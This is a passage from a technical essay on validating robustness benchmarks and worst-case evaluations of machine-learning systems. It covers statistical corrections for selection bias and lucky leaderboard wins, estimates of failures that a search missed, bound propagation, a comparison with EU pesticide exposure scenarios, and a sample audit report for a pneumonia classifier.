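On CIFAR-100, the detector that looks best by the usual method is the worst on a new dataset, and does worse than a formula with no parameters to fit.

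Lee and Kang attribute most of this to detectors whose input shows which category an image resembles. For example, if the unfamiliar dataset consists of fabric patterns that the classifier rates as most similar to carpets, the detector can learn that anything close to a carpet is unfamiliar. That rule works for the rest of the fabric patterns but fails on medical scans. To test this explanation, they gave two detectors the same distances between an image and each category. One detector received the distances in a fixed category order, and the other received them sorted by size, which hid the category each distance belonged to. For every classifier they tried, the gap between the two scores was larger with the unsorted distances.

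Tuning can be harmless if it uses a dataset that the benchmark sets aside for this purpose. When Lee and Kang adjusted a single number on such a dataset, scores on the other datasets were not inflated. Adjusting the same number on the dataset used for the final score inflated the result by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

### Checks before trusting a robustness benchmark

Most of the following checks need only the benchmark's data and a few extra models. The third needs many more models, though published results can sometimes be used instead.

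1. Test the suspected shortcut alone. For example, cover the animal in each photograph, train a model on the backgrounds, and run it on the benchmark. If it does almost as well there as on familiar data, the benchmark can't expose a system that relies on backgrounds.

2. Include a model that is fragile by design. Train it on data in which the shortcut always gives the right answer, then see where the benchmark ranks it. If it does about as well as the others, a good score from a real system is weak evidence of robustness to that shortcut.

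3. Plot accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on the benchmark for many different models. If the points form a tight rising line, the benchmark adds little to an ordinary test when choosing between models. A handful of models is not enough. With ten, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues needed 610 models for the tumour slides and 1,010 for the everyday photographs before one more model changed the correlation by less than 1%.

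4. Look at each site, group and task before averaging, and recalculate the ranking with each task left out in turn. If the winner changes, report the range of results instead of a single winner.

5. Find out how the benchmark's makers chose the cases. If they used a model to select hard ones, leave that model and its close relatives out of the comparison, and report accuracy on the unfiltered collection as well.

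6. Ask how the developer chose the final version of the system. A developer who picked the version with the best score on the benchmark has used up its value as an independent test, and one who picked on familiar data may have favoured a shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a training method as incomplete unless it comes with a rule for this choice.

7. If the benchmark merges several datasets, train a simple classifier to name the source of each case. If it succeeds and the sources differ in how often each answer is correct, retrain the system with one whole dataset left out at a time. Datasets that share a method of collection should be left out together, because otherwise the system will still have seen data much like the test.

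## Checking that the worst case found is real

A search for the worst case can overstate a system's robustness by missing the true worst case. It can also understate robustness by selecting a case where the system did badly partly by chance. Both errors can occur in the same search, and they need different remedies.

### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of 50 groups, and the evaluator has 100 test cases from each group. The measured error rate for a group will have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so most groups will show a rate between 7% and 13%. But the evaluator reports the highest of the 50 rates, which will be about 17% on average, even though no group is weaker than the others. If the evaluator collected new data, a different group would probably have the highest rate, again around 17%.

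The exaggeration grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the number of cases in each. With 1,000 groups of 100 cases, the worst group would show about 21%, compared with about 12% for 50 groups of 1,000 cases. An algorithm that forms its own groups may search through many thousands of them, and the evaluator may not know how many.

The remedy is to search for the worst group in one half of the data and measure its error rate in the other. In the example, each group then has 50 cases in each half. The worst group in the search half will have an error rate of about 20%, because smaller samples vary more. In the other half, the same group will average 10%, because its bad luck does not carry over. The evaluator should report this second figure with its 95% confidence interval, which is wide here, at about 3% to 22% for five errors in 50 cases. All the images from one patient have to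 go into the same half, or some of the luck will carry over.

Splitting the data makes the search more likely to miss the worst group. Suppose one of the 50 groups has a true error rate of 20%. A search that uses all 100 cases per group will pick this group about 73% of the time, but one that uses only half of them will pick it about 46% of the time. When the search picks a different group, the held-out score will be about 10%, and the evaluator will have missed the problem. On average, the chosen group's error rate is 23% on the search half and 15% on the held-out half, while the true worst-case risk is 20%.

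The truth lies between the two averages for a general reason. If $L(g)$ is the true loss in group $g$, $\hat{L}(g)$ is its measured loss in the search half and $\hat{g}$ is the group that the search picks, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat{g})\big] \;\le\; \max_g L(g) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_g \hat{L}(g)\big]$$

The left side holds because no group can be worse than the worst one, and the right side holds because random error can only raise the highest of several measurements on average. An evaluator who has measured every group in the allowed set should therefore report both scores. If the search covered only part of the allowed set, the right side no longer holds, and the worst-case risk could be higher than either score.

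Evaluators with too little data to split can score all the groups on all the data and demand stronger evidence before calling any group weak. If 50 groups of 100 cases all have the normal error rate of 10%, the evaluator should expect to see a group with 17 errors by chance. The chance that any group reaches 21 errors is about 4%, so a group with that many deserves a closer look.

### The same bias at the top of leaderboards

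Leaderboards for language models have this problem in reverse. They single out the highest score instead of the lowest, so luck flatters the winner. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on 14 leaderboards in November 2026 and proposed a correction:

1. Draw a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, with replacement, that is smaller than the full set. For 500 tasks they draw 268.
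2. Rank the models on this sample, and note how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds the same model's score on the full set.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply by the square root of the sample's share of the tasks (here about 0.73), because scores on the full set vary less than scores on a sample.

The result estimates how much chance raises the top score. The samples have to be smaller than the full set so that chance differences between the models on the full set matter less than the random variation from drawing each sample.

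One of the leaderboards was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software problems. In a snapshot from February 2026, two of its 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The correction lowers both to 78.3%. This 0.9-point drop is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the leaderboard's record score during 2025. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the data cannot separate the top 13 entries.

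Across all 14 leaderboards, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The largest correction was for an instruction-following test with 81 models and only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, repeating this 200 times per benchmark. The winner scored an average of 2.38 points lower on the other half. After the correction, the average gap was 0.73 points. In simulations where they knew each model's true ability, the correction reduced the inflation in the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21.

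The method corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for models that saw the tasks in training, developers who submit many versions, or differences between repeated runs of one model. It can also overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise. Xu and colleagues found that low-ranked models look worse than they are for the same reason that winners look better. An evaluator could therefore adapt the method to the worst of many groups by resampling the cases within each group, though they tested it only on rankings of models.

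### Estimating what the search missed

A held-out score removes the effect of luck from the result for the worst case found, but it cannot reveal a worse case that the search missed. It is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case risk. Evaluators can check how much to trust this bound by searching again with other methods, planting known failures to see whether the search finds them, or calculating an upper bound.

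Repeating the same search from new starting points takes little extra work, but all the repeats share the method's weaknesses. If a classifier's gradient has vanished, for example, every gradient search will stop in the same way. Adding a search that works differently is more informative, such as one that uses no gradients, one that checks combinations of recorded features, or a team of people trying to make the system fail. Each of these adds roughly the full work of a separate search.

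The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many weak groups both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population similarly, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Suppose one search finds 20 weak groups, another finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second search found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If it found 60% of all weak groups, then its 15 imply a total of 25, and the two searches together have found 23 of them. If only three groups appeared on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 100, and the searches would have found 32. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. Similar searches tend to find the same easy failures, which makes the estimated total too low.

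An evaluator can also plant failures and see whether the search finds them. This needs no retraining if the search only covers existing data. A colleague changes some of the system's recorded answers to wrong ones for, say, women over 70 examined on one model of scanner, without telling the person running the search. Repeating this with groups of different sizes and error rates shows how small a weakness the search can detect. Planting a fault in a system that responds to new inputs takes more work, because somebody has to train a faulty version.

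If a search finds 18 of 20 planted failures, its true detection rate is probably between 68% and 99%. Even a search that finds all 20 could be missing up to about 14% of such failures. These estimates also apply only to failures like the planted ones. People plant weaknesses they can describe, and a real weakness may depend on something nobody has recorded.

Of these checks, only an upper bound can rule out a worse case. Some upper bounds take almost no work to compute. For example, if a system errs on 2% of all cases, no subpopulation that makes up at least a fifth of the data can have an error rate above 10%. In 100 cases there would be 2 errors, and even if both fell in the same group of 20, that group's error rate would be 10%. The bound is the average error rate divided by the smallest allowed share. It is much more useful for an accurate system than for a poor one. For the worst fifth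 in the earlier ten-group example, the bound is 50%, while the true error rate is 29.5%.

For changes to inputs, software can calculate the range of values each part of a neural network could take. Suppose one unit computes $2x - y$, where $x$ can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and $y$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The software passes this range on to the next layer, and so on to the final answer. If the correct answer always keeps the highest score, no permitted change can cause an error.

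The ranges soon become too wide, because this simple method does not track how the values depend on one another. If two units both equal $x$, their difference is always zero, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The extra width adds up over many layers, and the software may fail to prove that a robust network is safe. More exact methods track the dependencies but take far longer. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, list verification of this kind among the most computationally demanding parts of an assessment. Such verification also needs an exact mathematical description of the permitted changes, which is possible for a limit on each pixel but not for "any X-ray that a new hospital might take".

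A search and a proof together give a range for robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 100 images, a search finds damaging changes to 10 of them, and a proof rules out such changes for 76. The other 14 are undecided, so robust accuracy on these images lies between 76% and 90%, and reporting only one of those figures would hide the uncertainty.

### What zero failures can show

Sometimes an evaluator runs many random tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

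$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 tests without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure. For $n$ tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$ with no failures, $4.7/n$ with one and $6.3/n$ with two.

The tests have to be independent. Three hundred prompts made by wording 30 requests ten ways each may give little more information than 30 prompts would, and for 30 prompts the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%. The tests also have to be drawn at random from the mix of cases in question. A search that tries 10,000 inputs without finding a failure does not show that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, because the search chose those inputs.

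The limit on the failure rate applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. An evaluator can extend it to other mixes of the same cases by capping how much more common any kind of case can become. If no kind can become more than five times as common, the failure rate cannot rise more than fivefold, so a limit of 1% becomes 5%. The result sets no limit for kinds of cases that could not have appeared in the tests.

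### How Europe's water scenarios compare with real streams

Pesticide regulators have used their worst-case scenarios for long enough that researchers can compare them with measurements, an advantage over most evaluators of AI. The comparisons have given mixed results, and people still dispute what they mean.

Besides its groundwater scenarios, FOCUS developed a four-step method for predicting pesticide concentrations in streams, ditches and ponds. Step 1 makes extremely cautious assumptions. Step 3 simulates ten realistic worst-case scenarios across Europe, and step 4 adds protective measures such as unsprayed strips beside the water. FOCUS claimed that the highest prediction from the ten scenarios would represent at least the 90th percentile of real exposure.

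Knäbel, Stehle and colleagues (2012), in *Regulatory FOCUS Surface Water Models Fail to Predict Insecticide Concentrations*, compared the predictions with 122 insecticide concentrations measured in 22 field studies. They expected at most 10% of the measurements to exceed the step 3 predictions. The table shows the share of measurements that exceeded the predictions at each step.

| Prediction | Measurements in water above it | Measurements in sediment above it |
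|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4% | 0% |
| Step 2 | 14% | 13% |
| Step 3 | 23% | 42% |
| Step 3, with actual field conditions | 43% | 78% |
| Step 4 | 31% | 49% |

The fourth row is the most worrying. The model underestimated more of the measurements when Knäbel and colleagues replaced the standard assumptions with the real weather, fields and doses. This suggests that the cautious inputs had been hiding errors in the model. The predictions also showed no positive relationship with the measurements at any step, so a high prediction did not indicate a high concentration. Farmers ignoring the unsprayed strips could explain part of the step 4 result, but not the 23% at step 3, because step 3 assumes no such strips.

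Schriever, Jene and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The European regulatory system for plant protection products*. They work for the pesticide makers BASF, Syngenta and Bayer and for a German industry association. They cite an earlier review that found only three of the 22 field studies, with 17 measurements, suitable for the comparison. The other studies came from outside the EU or from places with other sources of pesticide, such as runoff from farmyards. They add that some measurements would be expected to exceed a prediction set at the 90th percentile.

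The second objection is correct but cannot by itself explain the 23%. A related problem is that Knäbel and colleagues collected peak concentrations from published studies, which are not a random sample of streams and days. Like a search scored on its own data, a collection of peaks will contain more extreme values than the 90th percentile allows for. But many of the studies sampled on fixed dates and probably missed the true peaks. When researchers sampled in response to events such as heavy rain, 37% of the samples exceeded the step 3 prediction.

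In response to the objection about location, Knäbel (2016) ran a better test in a doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of Exposure Modelling Strategies*, using only European measurements of insecticides. Of 397 values, 11% exceeded the step 3 prediction, close to the 10% that FOCUS's claim implies. But in a stricter subset, limited to high values that certainly came from agriculture, 26% exceeded it.

The most recent comparison found even less underestimation. Scharlach, Boström and colleagues (2026), in *Confronting pesticide exposure predictions from different models to observations*, used measurements of 36 pesticides from a monitoring programme that sampled 124 sections of small German streams whenever the water rose by at least 5 cm. The average step 3 prediction was below the 90th percentile of the measurements for only one pesticide, and below the maximum for seven. As in 2012, better information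 made the predictions less protective. When they put real land-use data into a simpler model, its typical error shrank, but the number of pesticides it underestimated rose from one to ten out of 59.

Step 3 therefore seems to be roughly as strict as FOCUS intended for many pesticides in Germany, but not reliably so. When EFSA revised the scenarios, Adriaanse, Boivin and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scientific report of EFSA on the 'repair action'* that it was difficult to quantify what percentile of places the scenarios represent, so regulators cannot easily say how strict Step 3 is. The revision extended the simulations from 12 or 16 months to 20 years, which made the results depend much less on the exact day of spraying. Adriaanse and colleagues also showed that the scenarios, which FOCUS had designed around concentrations in water, do not give cautious estimates for sediment, because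 the simulated sediment contains too little organic carbon to hold much pesticide. They recommended a separate set of scenarios for sediment.

### One worst soil for every pesticide

Germany checks the risk to its groundwater with a single scenario, Hamburg, for every pesticide. *Effect of pesticide fate parameters and their uncertainty* (*Pest Management Science*, 2011) gave reason to doubt that one scenario could be enough. It found that the ranking of soils and climates by leaching differs between pesticides, and that these differences mattered more than uncertainty about the properties of each pesticide. It recommends aiming at a higher percentile and using a range of pesticides to select the scenario.

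In February 2026 the German Environment Agency published a test of the Hamburg scenario. In *Protect groundwater from plant protection products*, Klein, Klein and colleagues (2026) built a model that simulates leaching across all of Germany's farmland and compared its results with Hamburg's. The nationwide simulation gave stricter results for a relatively high proportion of the pesticides and their breakdown products, even though Hamburg's soil came from a search for a worst case.

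Hamburg's rank also depended on the model, and fell when Klein and colleagues added runoff, drainage and the fast flow of water through cracks and worm burrows. They also tried several replacement scenarios on 11 pesticides and 34 breakdown products, and found it difficult to recommend any single one. In their view, only a simulation of the whole country can match the intended percentile for every substance. Until regulators adopt such a simulation, they could multiply Hamburg's results by a safety factor.

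However, the project compared one model with another. It could not compare the results with measured groundwater nationwide, so nobody yet knows whether the new model is more accurate or only gives more cautious estimates.

An AI evaluator who reuses data from one difficult hospital or one set of hard prompts for every system runs the same risk as a regulator who relies on Hamburg. It is worth repeating the search for each new system and keeping the old test only for comparison.

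### Watching the system in use

Evaluators can tell whether the allowed set was large enough only from cases that arrive after release, so they have to plan how to collect those cases.

Many companies watch for changes in a system's inputs because correct answers arrive late. A bank, for example, may not learn for months whether a borrower will default. But Leest and colleagues point out that changes in the inputs are only weakly related to changes in performance. A fault that wipes out a whole group of features may do little harm, while a short delay in updating one feature may do a lot. An alarm about changed inputs is therefore a reason to measure the loss in performance, but it doesn't show how large that loss is.

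The simplest way to measure the error rate is to have people check a random sample of the system's answers. With 300 cases a month and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. Rare groups will hardly appear in such a sample, so the evaluator should also draw extra cases from the conditions that did worst in testing and analyse them separately.

The evaluator can then use the same check that Knäbel and colleagues applied to FOCUS. Suppose the worst case was meant to be the 90th percentile of hospitals, and 20 hospitals now use the system. About two should have a higher loss than the test predicted. If the test was as severe as intended, the chance of five or more hospitals exceeding the predicted loss is only about 4%, so five would be good evidence that the test was too mild. Each hospital needs enough checked cases, or some will exceed the prediction by chance.

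When that happens, the evaluator should find out what the high-loss hospitals have in common, add it to the allowed set and search again. Each new version of the system also needs a new search, since its weaknesses may be different. Failures from real use make excellent test cases until the developer trains on them. After that, a good score may mean only that the system has learned those cases, so the evaluator should hold some back from training.

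### What a test report should contain

In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues set out what a robustness audit should cover. They drew 43 requirements from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. They also added a requirement that the practitioners suggested, about components from outside suppliers. Nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the requirements are better at finding problems.

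According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a claim of robustness has to identify the system, the behaviour that counts as acceptable, the conditions, and the criterion for passing. "The model is robust" identifies at most the system. They stress that evidence about one type of change does not carry over to others. For example, a classifier that tolerates noise may still fail in fog. Auditors also have to state the audit's scope and limits, and when to revisit its conclusions.

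The report on a worst-case test should state the loss, the allowed set, the severity, how hard the evaluator searched, the held-out estimate and what nobody searched. It should also state what access the evaluator had to the system. An evaluator who can only send inputs and read answers cannot follow gradients, so their failure to find problems is weaker evidence that the system is robust.

Here is a short invented example for a classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays.

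| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 3.2 misses at most 15% of pneumonia cases in every subpopulation in the allowed set |
| Loss | 1 for each missed case of pneumonia, 0 for each detected case; false alarms reported separately |
| Allowed set | Subpopulations of adult pneumonia patients at six hospitals, defined by age, sex, department and scanner model |
| Severity | At least 20% of patients, so no group can become more than five times as common; the largest increase seen between two of the hospitals was 3.4 times |
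| Search effort | Two methods on 2,000 cases, with access to the classifier's scores but not its internal workings; they found 18 of 20 planted weak groups |
| Result in the search half | 16% missed in the worst subpopulation, mostly patients over 75 examined on portable machines |
| Held-out estimate | 52 of 400 missed, or 13% (95% confidence interval 10% to 17%) |
| Not searched | Children, scanner models absent from the six hospitals, wrongly recorded ages, deliberate tampering |
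| Next review | After any new version or new scanner, or when 300 checked cases at one hospital show more than 15% missed |

The held-out estimate of 13% is below the 15% limit, but its confidence interval extends above the limit and the search may have missed something worse, so the evaluator cannot confirm the claim. If the estimate were still 13% with 1,600 held-out cases from that subpopulation instead of 400, the interval would run from about 11% to 15%, and the remaining doubt would be mostly about what the search had missed.
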